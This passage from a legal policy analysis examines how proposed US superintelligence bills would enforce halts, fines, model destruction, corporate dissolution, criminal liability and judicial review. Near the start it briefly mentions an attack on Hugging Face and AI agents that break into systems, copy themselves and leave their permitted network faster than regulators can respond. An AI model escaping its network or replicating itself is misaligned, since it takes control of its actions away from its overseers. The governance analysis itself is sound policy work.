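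A statute could go further and require the agency to explain in writing why an order covers one company's model and not a rival's with similar test results. Under that rule, the government would have had to respond in June to Anthropic's claim that much weaker models could do the same thing. If a commission runs the system, its chair could issue the first order alone, but the order should lapse after seven days unless a majority of the members confirm it. These rules would not stop a president determined to punish a company, but they would produce a record that a judge could review. Foreign governments also have a stake in these orders. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a US "kill switch" over technology that other countries use.

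Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would rather have mandatory monitoring, according to Giella, who quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The Hugging Face attack is evidence against his claim that AI systems don't yet grab computers autonomously, but not against his claim that they can still be shut down. Regulators need monitoring anyway, because they can't order a halt to something they haven't noticed. But if they could only monitor, they would have to rely on the company to stop voluntarily.

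The objection about speed is harder to answer. Under H.R. 9917, a company would have 15 days to report an incident. In that time, the 50,000 chips in the example could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a fifth of the whole training run. AI agents can break into a system and copy themselves in far less time than an official needs to read a report, consult two other departments as the bill requires, and draft an order.

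The developer therefore has to be the first to halt training. Each license could list events that require an immediate halt, such as a test score above the forecast, an agent outside its permitted network or a monitoring system that stops working. Software could trigger the halt without waiting for a manager's approval, and the developer would have an hour to tell the agency. The agency would issue its own order if the developer missed the event, disputed it or wanted to restart too soon. It could test these procedures by ordering unannounced drills on live training runs and timing the halts.

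## Civil fines, loss of license and dissolution of companies

An emergency order can halt a training run, but the company may still profit if what it has already built is worth more than the penalty. The statute therefore also needs sanctions that take away that profit.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break the law if the expected gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $2 billion by training a model without a license and reaching the market before its rivals. If the agency has a 50% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $4 billion to deter the developer.

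Destroying the model lowers that figure. If the agency acts before the company earns anything from it, the company loses the $2 billion and also pays the fine.

| Chance of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps the model | Fine needed if the agency destroys it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 80% | $2.5 billion | $500 million |
| 95% | $2.1 billion | $105 million |

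The inspectors and hardware reports that make detection likely can thus do more than a larger fine.

No fine may be large enough to deter a company from building superintelligence. A founder who sees a 10 percent chance of building a company worth $10 trillion expects to gain $1 trillion, and a court can't collect more than the company owns. Fines can enforce the licensing rules, but the ban has to rely mainly on stopping the work, destroying the model and punishing individuals.

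### What the daily fines add up to

S. 2938 would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day, whereas the FRONTIER Act would generally make that amount the maximum. H.R. 9917 would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. For comparison, Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $403 billion in 2025.

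| Daily fine | Over a year | Share of $30 billion in revenue | Share of $403 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $365 million | 1.2% | 0.09% |
| $2 million | $730 million | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| $10 million | $3.65 billion | 12% | 0.9% |
| $20 million | $7.3 billion | 24% | 1.8% |

Renting the 50,000 chips in the earlier example costs $2.4 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day is less than half the developer's computing bill. Over a 69-day run, the fine would add $69 million to a computing cost of about $167 million. A company expecting to earn $2 billion would pay the fine rather than stop the run.

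Fixed fines also deter less as the industry grows. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion, and a year of $1 million daily fines would have taken 4 percent of it. By April, the same fines would have taken only 1.2 percent. Adjusting them for inflation would barely offset this decline.

One advantage of daily fines is that they grow while a company hides a violation. If the developer finished its run and secretly kept the model for another year, fines of $20 million a day would total about $8.7 billion. For this to work, the fines should accrue from the first day of the violation, even if the agency learns of it much later, and continue for as long as the company holds the weights, except under the safe harbor for developers who report a forbidden trait.

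A high minimum fine is too harsh for minor violations. Under S. 2938, withholding a document for ten days could cost $10 million. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, and in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep the $357,144 that a traveler had failed to report taking abroad. Congress should save the largest fines for training without a license, defying an order or lying about test results.

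### Fines tied to revenue, training cost or profit

The EU AI Act scales its fines to the size of the company. *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) gives the maximum as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, and dismisses this as a mere cost compared with prison. But for a company with $30 billion in turnover, 7 percent is $2.1 billion, which would wipe out the gain in the example if detection were nearly certain. The more serious weakness is that the 7 percent rate applies only to practices the EU Act prohibits. The maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is higher.

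California's SB 1047 would have capped some fines for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used for training. The table applies each method to the 69-day run.

| Basis of the fine | Company with $30 billion in revenue | Laboratory with no revenue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million a day | $1.38 billion | $1.38 billion | Loses force as companies grow |
| 7% of yearly revenue | $2.1 billion | Nothing, without a fixed alternative | Misses companies that live on investors' money |
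| 10% of training cost | $17 million | $17 million | Falls as training gets cheaper |
| Profit from the violation | Depends on later sales | Probably nothing | Developers may lose money for years |

Congress could set the maximum fine at the highest of three amounts: a daily sum, a percentage of revenue and several times the training cost. A maximum based on profit could miss much of the gain the fine is meant to remove, because a developer can lose money every year while its share price rises, and investors would pay for a breakthrough long before customers did. The percentage should apply to the revenue of the whole corporate group, and the parent company should be liable for the fine. Otherwise a large company could do its riskiest training in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

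### Losing a license or federal contracts

A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in about $82 million a day. If all of that came from licensed models, suspending its deployment license would cost it four times as much in sales as the largest daily fine in the House bills. Suspension would also hurt innocent customers, such as hospitals and banks, so an agency might hesitate to use it. A milder version would let the company keep serving customers but bar it from starting new training runs. The company would still earn money from its chips but would lose ground to its rivals, which is a fitting penalty if it broke the rules to gain an advantage over them.

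Excluding a company from federal contracts would be a fairly weak penalty. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than 1 percent of $30 billion. The loss would be larger if the government also stopped its contractors from using the company's models. Federal purchasing rules allow agencies to exclude a company only to protect the government and expressly forbid exclusion as punishment, so Congress would have to authorize it as a penalty. Congress could follow the Clean Water Act, which, after certain criminal convictions, bars federal agencies from buying from the facility where the violation happened until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the owner has corrected the problem.

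### Destroying the model

The Federal Trade Commission has already made companies delete AI models. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo storage company Everalbum had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built from children's data and to pay $1.5 million. Because both companies settled, no court had to decide whether the commission could order the deletions. A superintelligence statute should expressly grant the power to order deletion.

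The order should cover backups, partly trained versions, and smaller models that the company trained on the forbidden model's outputs. Inspectors can compare stored files with the company's training records, and company officers can swear that no other copies exist, but nobody can prove that an employee did not take one home. The order also cannot recall weights that the company has published.

Destroying the model also leaves the staff's knowledge intact. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a team that spent $167 million on the model could rebuild it a year later for about $59 million. The agency should therefore keep inspecting the company after the model is destroyed.

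### The "corporate death penalty"

The only penalty for companies in Sanders and Casar's summary of S. 5493 is the "corporate death penalty", which would apply to any entity that attempts to violate or circumvent the bans or the pause. In September, Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’* that Sanders's office had not explained how the penalty would work or whether it would involve liquidating a company's assets. According to Ganglani, the maximum penalty for companies in the introduced bill is dissolution by a court.

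The bill also provides for federal charters, but the penalty cannot depend on them alone. A charter can create a corporation or permit an existing one to do a certain kind of business. The charter Stan describes is required for building or selling advanced AI, so it works like a license. Losing it would end a company's AI business but not the company. Nobody would hold a charter during the pause, and afterward a company training a model in secret would probably not have applied for one.

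Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further and require a charter for every AI company. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she says the plan borrows from national bank charters and would shut down companies that do not comply. The plan would give the government a charter to revoke, but it would cover thousands of companies that could never build superintelligence.

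A corporation without a federal charter exists under state law. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware's attorney general can ask a state court to revoke a corporation's charter for abusing its powers, but Congress cannot order a state's attorney general to do so. Congress can instead authorize federal judges to dissolve companies. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970, written against organized crime, lets federal judges order the dissolution of "any enterprise" while protecting the rights of innocent people. S. 5493 should use similar language and specify which companies in a corporate group it covers, because a judge would be much less willing to dissolve all of Alphabet over one team's model than to dissolve a small laboratory.

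Regulators have shown the same reluctance with banks. A 1992 law requires the federal regulator to consider ending a national bank's charter after a money laundering conviction. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering in 2024, it paid about $3 billion in penalties and had to limit its growth in the United States, but it kept its charter. A large AI company may reasonably expect similar treatment.

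If a court dissolved a company, it could not easily reverse the damage. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and most of its 28,000 American employees had to find other work. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. An AI statute should delay the final dissolution until appeals are over and have a court-appointed receiver run the company in the meantime.

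If dissolution were the only corporate penalty, a company that had made a minor attempt to get around the pause would risk no further penalty by going on to build superintelligence. Smaller penalties for smaller violations, and a large reduction for companies that stop and report themselves, would give it a reason not to continue.

### What happens to weights, chips and staff

In an ordinary dissolution, a liquidator sells the company's assets, pays its creditors and gives shareholders whatever remains. A forbidden model might be the most valuable asset, and the liquidator would normally have a duty to get the best price. The statute must therefore exclude the weights and the code that produced them from the sale and require the liquidator to hand them to the agency for destruction. Lawful models could go to another license holder so that customers would not suddenly lose their service.

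The receiver could sell the chips to pay creditors, but only to buyers who pass the agency's customer checks. In the earlier example, the chips are worth up to $1.5 billion. If the government took them as a forfeiture instead, lenders and unpaid suppliers might bear part of the punishment.

Staff are harder to deal with because a rival could hire them all. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the company's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave. A dissolved company's team could be working together again at a rival within days, with the same knowledge and more chips. A court could temporarily bar those who knowingly took part in the violation from frontier work. Barring everyone would punish safety researchers and junior engineers who had no say in the decision. The new employer could also be required, as a condition of its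 license, to report any attempt to rebuild the model.

### Juries and the agency's power to fine

The Securities and Exchange Commission used to have its own judges impose fines for fraud, including a $300,000 fine on George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury, because the fine was meant to punish and the charge resembled a common-law suit for fraud. The commission now has to take such cases to federal court.

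An AI agency could argue that its fines are like those in *Atlas Roofing* (1977), where the Court allowed a federal agency to fine employers, without a jury, for breaking workplace safety rules. Like those rules, a ban on training a model without a license has no counterpart in common law. But the *Jarkesy* majority read *Atlas Roofing* narrowly and gave great weight to the punitive purpose of the fine before it, and a fine of $20 million a day is plainly punitive.

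Two appeals courts then disagreed about fines imposed by the Federal Communications Commission. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million fine against AT&T for mishandling customers' location data, while the Second Circuit upheld a $47 million fine against Verizon for similar conduct. The Second Circuit reasoned that Verizon could have refused to pay and had a jury trial when the government sued to collect. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear both cases. An AI statute can avoid this dispute by limiting the agency to proposing a fine, which the company would owe only if it agreed to pay or lost in federal court. The jury would decide whether the company broke the law, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the judge could then set the amount.

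This would be slow, because federal civil cases that go to trial often take more than two years, while the run in the example takes 69 days. To act faster, the agency would have to rely on stop orders and license suspensions. It would still have those powers, because *Jarkesy* concerned fines.

A fine of $20 million a day would reach $14.6 billion if it kept accumulating during a two-year court case, and few companies would risk a trial. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that the government cannot use enormous penalties to scare companies out of challenging a law. The fine should therefore stop accumulating once the company obeys the order, even if it is still fighting the order in court.

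Congress can also make sure there is money to collect. Surface mining companies must post a bond before they get a permit, so the government can restore the land if they don't. An AI developer could post a bond of three times its training cost, or about $500 million for the run in the example. The agency could use part of the bond immediately to secure the site and the weights, and hold the rest until a jury had ruled on the fine.

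## Criminal offenses and the liability of company officers

S. 5493 relies on prison sentences, which punish executives personally, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a company's fines. Under the summary by Sanders and Casar, anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years.

### The act and the state of mind

A crime normally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, or mens rea, as Just Security, an online law journal, explains in an article on generative AI. The acts in S. 5493 are developing, possessing, funding and deploying a forbidden system. The drafter also has to choose what the defendant must have known about the system:

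- Intent: the defendant wanted it to have the forbidden trait.
- Knowledge: the defendant was aware that it had the trait, or practically certain that it would.
- Recklessness: the defendant was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it had the trait, and went ahead anyway.
- Negligence: the defendant should have noticed such a risk.
- Strict liability: the defendant's state of mind does not matter.

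Many federal crimes also require the defendant to act "willfully", which usually means knowing that the conduct is illegal.

S. 5493's criminal penalties cover recklessness, according to Reason. That is understandable, because nobody can be certain what a model can do halfway through training, so a knowledge standard would excuse almost everyone until the test results came in. But a recklessness standard works badly with the bill's broad list of precursor traits. Anyone at a leading AI company who has read the list knows there is a substantial risk that the company's model can deceive humans. The only remaining defense would be that the risk was justified, which a jury would decide afterward.

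Federal law has no general crime of attempt, so the statute would have to make attempts a crime itself. This matters more for a superintelligence ban than for most laws, because prosecutors who had to wait for a finished system might act too late. To prove an attempt, they would have to show that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it, such as starting the training run. A researcher who recklessly came close to the threshold but stopped short would therefore not be guilty of attempt. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, and the general federal conspiracy statute carries up to five years in prison unless Congress sets a different term.

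"Circumvent" is a riskier word because it could cover legal conduct. A company that limits a training run to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to stay below the pause's threshold of 10²⁵ has circumvented the pause in the everyday sense. The offense should name specific tricks, such as splitting one run between two companies or falsifying compute records.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act also has criminal provisions. The group's announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, describes civil and criminal liability for "non-compliance or misuse of AI systems". That phrase covers both a developer who skips a monthly test and a customer who uses a licensed model to design a pathogen, so the act needs very different criminal sentences for the two offenses. S. 5493 may already vary its sentences, since Cappelletti reports that the 20-year term would apply only "in some cases".

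### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The 20-year maximum is similar to the penalty for only one of the three main nuclear offenses, although Sanders and Casar say it resembles existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

| Offense | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or possessing an atomic weapon (42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b)) | Knowledge | 25 years to life |
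| Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons program (18 U.S.C. 832(a)) | Willful participation or knowing support | Up to 20 years |
| Running a reactor without a license (42 U.S.C. 2131 and 2272(a)) | Willfulness | Up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Developing a biological weapon (18 U.S.C. 175(a)) | Knowledge | Up to life |
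| Possessing a biological agent with no peaceful justification (18 U.S.C. 175(b)) | Knowledge | Up to 10 years |
| Sending a select agent to an unregistered person (18 U.S.C. 175b) | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe | Up to 5 years |
| Violating export controls (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Willfulness | Up to 20 years |
| Violating S. 5493 | Recklessness or worse | Up to 20 years |

Section 832(a) has the same maximum as S. 5493, but it covers helping someone else's weapons program. Anyone who knowingly works on an atomic bomb in the United States, or attempts or conspires to do so, faces at least 25 years in prison.

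S. 5493 carries a lighter sentence than the atomic weapons ban, but it requires much less proof of the defendant's state of mind because it covers recklessness, which none of the nuclear offenses does. Among the existing offenses in the table, only the one on select agents allows a conviction without proof of knowledge, and it has the shortest sentence.

If superintelligence is as dangerous as the sponsors believe, 20 years in prison is a low sentence for someone who builds it on purpose, since knowingly possessing the smallpox virus without government authority carries at least 25 years. But 20 years is very high for a researcher who misjudged an ambiguous test.

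Export law has the same maximum penalty as S. 5493 but covers only willful violations. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that an earlier Hawley bill against Chinese AI would have used the export penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, so downloading the DeepSeek app could have led to a long prison sentence. Prosecutors would probably never have brought such a case, but a willfulness requirement would not have ruled it out, because many people would have known about the ban.

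### Officers who did not take part

Chief executives rarely train models themselves, so prosecutors might have to charge them as accomplices, which ordinarily requires proving that the executive knew about the crime and meant to help. The responsible corporate officer doctrine removes that burden for certain offenses. It allows courts to convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, even if the officer took no part in it.

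The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from food and drug law. Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were mislabeled or too weak. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on whether the company was guilty. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction five to four because he had a "responsible share" in the shipments, although the dissenters pointed out that nobody had shown he knew about them. He received a fine and probation.

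*United States v. Park* (1975) extended this to a much larger company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to Park, who left the problem to his staff. Two months later the inspectors found rodents there again, and Park was fined $250. The Court held that officers must look for violations and prevent them, though they can defend themselves by showing they were powerless to do so. Park had reason to doubt his staff because he had received a similar warning about a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970.

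In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold three-month prison sentences for Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor that requires no mens rea, or guilty mind. They ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have sickened 56,000 people. Both judges in the majority relied on evidence that the DeCosters had been negligent, while the dissenter thought the Constitution required a guilty mind for a prison sentence.

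A three-month sentence divided the court, so courts would almost certainly reject a 20-year sentence that required no proof of a guilty mind (mens rea). In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a law that set a maximum of 10 years for possessing an unregistered machine gun and did not mention mens rea. Partly because of the harsh penalty, the Court required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew his rifle could fire automatically. He said it had never fired that way while he owned it. A developer could make a similar argument about a model with an ability that nobody had noticed. In 1985, another appeals court struck down a strict liability felony because its two-year maximum was too severe for a man who had sold a necklace of hawk and owl talons.

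Congress could safely use the responsible corporate officer doctrine for a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The offense would cover officers who had the power to prevent unlicensed training, skipped tests or late reports and did not use it. S. 5493's penalties do not depend on the doctrine because they require recklessness, which is a state of mind. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove what each executive was aware of.

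### What it took to convict Don Blankenship

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Don Blankenship was the chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy. Prosecutors first convicted lower-ranking employees, including the mine's superintendent, and did not indict Blankenship until November 2014.

Prosecutors had unusually good evidence. Blankenship received daily reports of safety violations at the mine, and production reports every half hour. He also secretly recorded his own phone calls, and the jury heard some of the recordings. The head of the subsidiary that ran the mine testified, under an immunity agreement, that Massey considered it cheaper to pay fines than to prevent the violations.

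The jury acquitted Blankenship of felonies that could have added decades to his sentence and convicted him only of a misdemeanor, conspiring to willfully violate safety standards. The judge imposed the maximum of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that reckless disregard of the standards could count as willfulness.

A chief executive who keeps no recordings and asks for no detailed reports would be much harder to convict. An AI statute can create some of the missing evidence by requiring companies to log who received each test result, who decided to continue and what reasons they gave. Prosecutors could then rely less on testimony from a subordinate granted immunity.

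Federal criminal penalties also depend on the Justice Department's willingness to prosecute. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) calls criminal liability the simplest way to restrain AI companies but does not expect the Trump administration's Justice Department to use it in the public interest. He looks to state prosecutors instead, and imagines them bringing criminal negligence cases after an AI system hacks a city's traffic controls or falsifies drug trial results. Existing criminal law can handle such cases, but only after someone has been hurt. Without a new statute, state prosecutors could not charge anyone merely for possessing a dangerous model.

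The president could pardon an executive convicted under S. 5493, and Congress cannot limit that power. Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, served four months in 2024 for failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering program, and President Trump pardoned him the following year. An executive with allies in the White House therefore has less to fear from the bill than the sentence it sets would suggest.

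### One training run and five people

Suppose a licensed developer is on day 50 of the 69-day run from the earlier example, and the law forbids any model that can complete at least half of a set of research tasks.

An engineer runs the test and sees the model complete 70 of 100 tasks. The engineer emails the safety lead but keeps the run going. The safety lead suspects that 40 of the tasks leaked into the training data. The model solved all 40 of those and half of the other 60, so the safety lead thinks there is about an even chance that the model is over the line. Idling 50,000 chips for a week to test the model again would cost $16.8 million, and the safety lead approves finishing the run.

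The chief executive never sees the score. A weekly summary mentioned that the model's research abilities were well ahead of the forecast, and the executive had already told staff that only a hardware failure should stop the run. An investor put in $500 million specifically because the company promised a model that could replace most of its researchers, but has heard nothing since. The cloud provider stores the weights and knows how large the run is but doesn't know what the model can do. The department later tests the model and finds that it was over the threshold on day 50.

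| | Intent | Knowledge | Recklessness | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Safety lead | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Chief executive | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Could go either way | Guilty |
| Investor | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Cloud provider | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

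Only the investor, who is the furthest from the machines, would be guilty under an intent standard, because the engineer and safety lead would have preferred a lower score. The investor is also guilty under the other standards, since courts normally treat intent as satisfying any lower requirement.

Under a knowledge standard, the engineer is guilty, but the engineer's two superiors probably are not. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it (willful blindness). Believing it was as likely as not is probably not enough. The chief executive might meet this test if there were evidence of an order to keep bad scores out of the weekly summaries.

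Recklessness is a good fit for the safety lead, who recognized a serious risk and took it to save money. The case against the chief executive depends on whether a jury believes "well ahead of the forecast" was enough of a warning. Strict liability would convict everyone. Even a cloud provider that had done nothing unusual would be guilty, because "possess" covers the weights on its disks.

The developer itself would be easier to convict than most of these people. A corporation is generally responsible for crimes that employees commit on the job and at least partly for its benefit, so the engineer's knowledge would be enough.

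Under S. 5493, the engineer who ran the test and raised the alarm would face the same maximum penalty as the investor. Congress could instead reserve the longest sentences, of 20 years or more, for people who intended to build a forbidden system or who knowingly kept one going when they had the authority to stop it. Reckless decisions might carry up to five years. An officer who merely failed to supervise would face the one-year misdemeanor. An engineer without authority over the run would be liable only for hiding or falsifying a result.

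### Certification by executives

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies to certify their companies' financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison, and willfully doing so carries up to 20.

An AI statute could require the chief executive to sign a similar statement each time a run's total compute doubles. The statement should give the latest scores and confirm that they are below the legal limits. In the example, the chief executive would have had to see the 70 or sign a false number. A general promise that the company "maintains adequate safeguards" would be much less useful, because an executive could sign it without learning anything and a prosecutor would struggle to prove it false.

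An executive who certifies a false report can still be acquitted. Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first to stand trial under the new law, over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, but Scrushy said they had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005. Subordinates could also deceive an executive at an AI company. The statute should therefore require whoever runs each test to sign the result too and send it directly to the agency.

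### Safe harbors for prompt reporting

The safe harbor for developers who report a forbidden trait might read:

> A person does not commit an offense by having developed or possessed a system with a prohibited capacity if, on learning of the capacity, the person immediately halts training and use, notifies the Department within 24 hours, and preserves the system and its records as the Department directs. This protection does not cover a person who intended the system to have the capacity.

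In the example, the clause would protect the engineer, who could not halt the run, only if it treated reporting to the agency as enough for employees without that authority. The safety lead would need a definition of "learning" that includes seeing a score above the limit, even if the score may be wrong. Otherwise a company could spend weeks debating whether it had learned anything.

Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that discloses a violation within 21 days of discovering it and corrects it, usually within 60, can avoid most of the fine and keep the agency from recommending that prosecutors charge it. But the policy excludes violations that a company discovers through monitoring the law already requires. If an AI statute copied that exclusion, the safe harbor would rarely apply, because companies would discover most violations through mandatory tests. The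 policy also leaves individual employees open to prosecution, so an employee may have good reason to hide a violation that the company would want to report.

The Constitution also gives lawmakers a reason to protect individuals. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to incriminate themselves, and in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968) the Supreme Court refused to let the government punish a gambler for failing to register, because registering would have given prosecutors evidence against him. Corporations have no such right. The duty to report should therefore fall on the company, and prosecutors should not be able to use an employee's report against that employee.

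The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill would reward companies for publishing a plan before anything goes wrong, but it would give them no reason to report a dangerous discovery. A company that carelessly failed to follow its plan would also keep the protection.

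### Whether prison terms discourage testing

Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers would avoid looking for regulated abilities becomes more serious when a test result can lead to prison. How serious depends on the state of mind the offense requires. If it requires knowledge, ignorance is a defense, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to test as little as possible. If recklessness is enough, refusing to test a model that is obviously close to the legal limit could itself be evidence of guilt. That is a good reason for S. 5493 to include recklessness, as long as it carries a shorter sentence than a knowing violation.

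Disclosure is harder to protect. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake right away. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and the American Nurses Association warned that the case would make other nurses afraid to report their errors.

Aviation handles this by separating reporting from enforcement. Pilots send reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If a pilot who inadvertently broke a rule files a report within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. An AI agency could use a similar system for near misses, such as a score within 10 points of the limit. But it could not keep the developer anonymous when a model is over the limit, because inspectors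 would need to find the model.

The statute should also set a separate penalty for skipping a compulsory test. If skipping a test carried up to five years in prison and promptly reporting a bad result carried no punishment, a rational executive would order the test. This safe harbor would not influence an executive who planned to build a forbidden model anyway, so the agency would also need its own testers inside the company.

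## How courts would review the agency's decisions

Developers would sue the agency for refusing a permit or stopping a training run, and some would challenge the statute itself. If Congress said nothing about court review, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would determine where and when they could sue.

### The default rules

Under the APA, anyone harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a federal district court to set it aside. A company can usually sue where it is based, where the agency is based, or where the events happened, and it has six years to do so. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts only when the decision first injures the person suing, so a company founded in 2040 could challenge a rule from 2028.

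A stop order would normally count as final, and so be open to challenge in court, as soon as the company received it. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to undo construction on land it considered a protected wetland. The agency argued that the couple could not go to court until it sued them, although they risked fines of up to $75,000 a day while they waited. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that they could sue at once.

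A court would review the agency's reasoning rather than test the model again. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", which mainly means that the agency must have considered the relevant evidence and explained its reasoning. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That would help the agency defend its forecasts of what a model will be able to do. The agency would get less deference in a dispute over what "automate" means, because under *Loper Bright* (2024) judges decide for themselves what a statute means.

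The main danger for a superintelligence law is that a judge can suspend an agency order before deciding whether it was lawful. A temporary restraining order can last 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. If the agency stopped the developer in the earlier example on day 50 of its 69-day run, the developer would need only about 19 more days. Unless a higher court stepped in, one restraining order and one extension would give it time to finish the model, even if the government later won the case.

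Challengers can also choose a court where they expect a sympathetic judge. In April 2023 a judge in Amarillo, Texas, who heard nearly all the civil cases filed there, suspended the Food and Drug Administration's 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court blocked the ruling two weeks later and in 2024 held that the plaintiffs had no right to sue.

The default rules protect companies from bad orders. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The department's evidence included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's plans to invest in 5G and AI. A judge in Washington blocked the listing in March, and the department dropped it in May.

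The company that received the June 2026 export order had less protection. Export law exempts the Commerce Department's licensing decisions from APA review, so a challenger has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. An administration that can choose between export law and a new AI statute may therefore prefer export law.

### One court and a short deadline

Congress can replace the default with a channeling clause, which sends challenges to one named court and usually sets a deadline for filing them. Four existing laws contain useful wording.

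The Hobbs Act of 1950 gives the federal courts of appeals "exclusive jurisdiction" to "enjoin, set aside, suspend" or "determine the validity of" the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final licensing orders. A challenger has 60 days to file, either in the appeals court for its home region or in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

Section 307(b) of the Clean Air Act sets a 60-day limit for filing challenges. Challenges to national rules go to the D.C. Circuit, and challenges to local or regional decisions go to the regional appeals courts. This division leads to lawsuits over which court should hear a challenge, and the Supreme Court decided two such cases in 2025. An AI statute could avoid these disputes by sending all challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

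Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the president block foreign purchases of American businesses. The president's decisions "shall not be subject to judicial review". A challenge to any other decision under the section "may be brought only" in the D.C. Circuit.

The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over "any challenge to this Act" and over decisions made under it. A superintelligence statute also needs language covering challenges to the statute because Congress itself would impose the ban, so a developer could challenge it as unconstitutional on the day it took effect, before the agency had made any decision. If the clause covered only the agency's orders, any district court could hear that lawsuit.

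| Law or bill | Court | Deadline | Can a defendant contest the decision later, when charged with violating it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs Act | D.C. Circuit or home appeals court | 60 days | Often yes |
| Clean Air Act, section 307(b) | D.C. Circuit or regional appeals court | 60 days | No |
| Foreign investment statute | D.C. Circuit | None stated | Not addressed |
| TikTok law | D.C. Circuit | 165 days for the law itself; 90 days for decisions under it | Not addressed |
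| H.R. 9917 | D.C. Circuit | 60 days | Not addressed |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Federal district court in Washington | None stated | No, for final orders |

### How quickly the TikTok case moved

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | President Biden signs the law, which gives TikTok's owner 270 days to sell |
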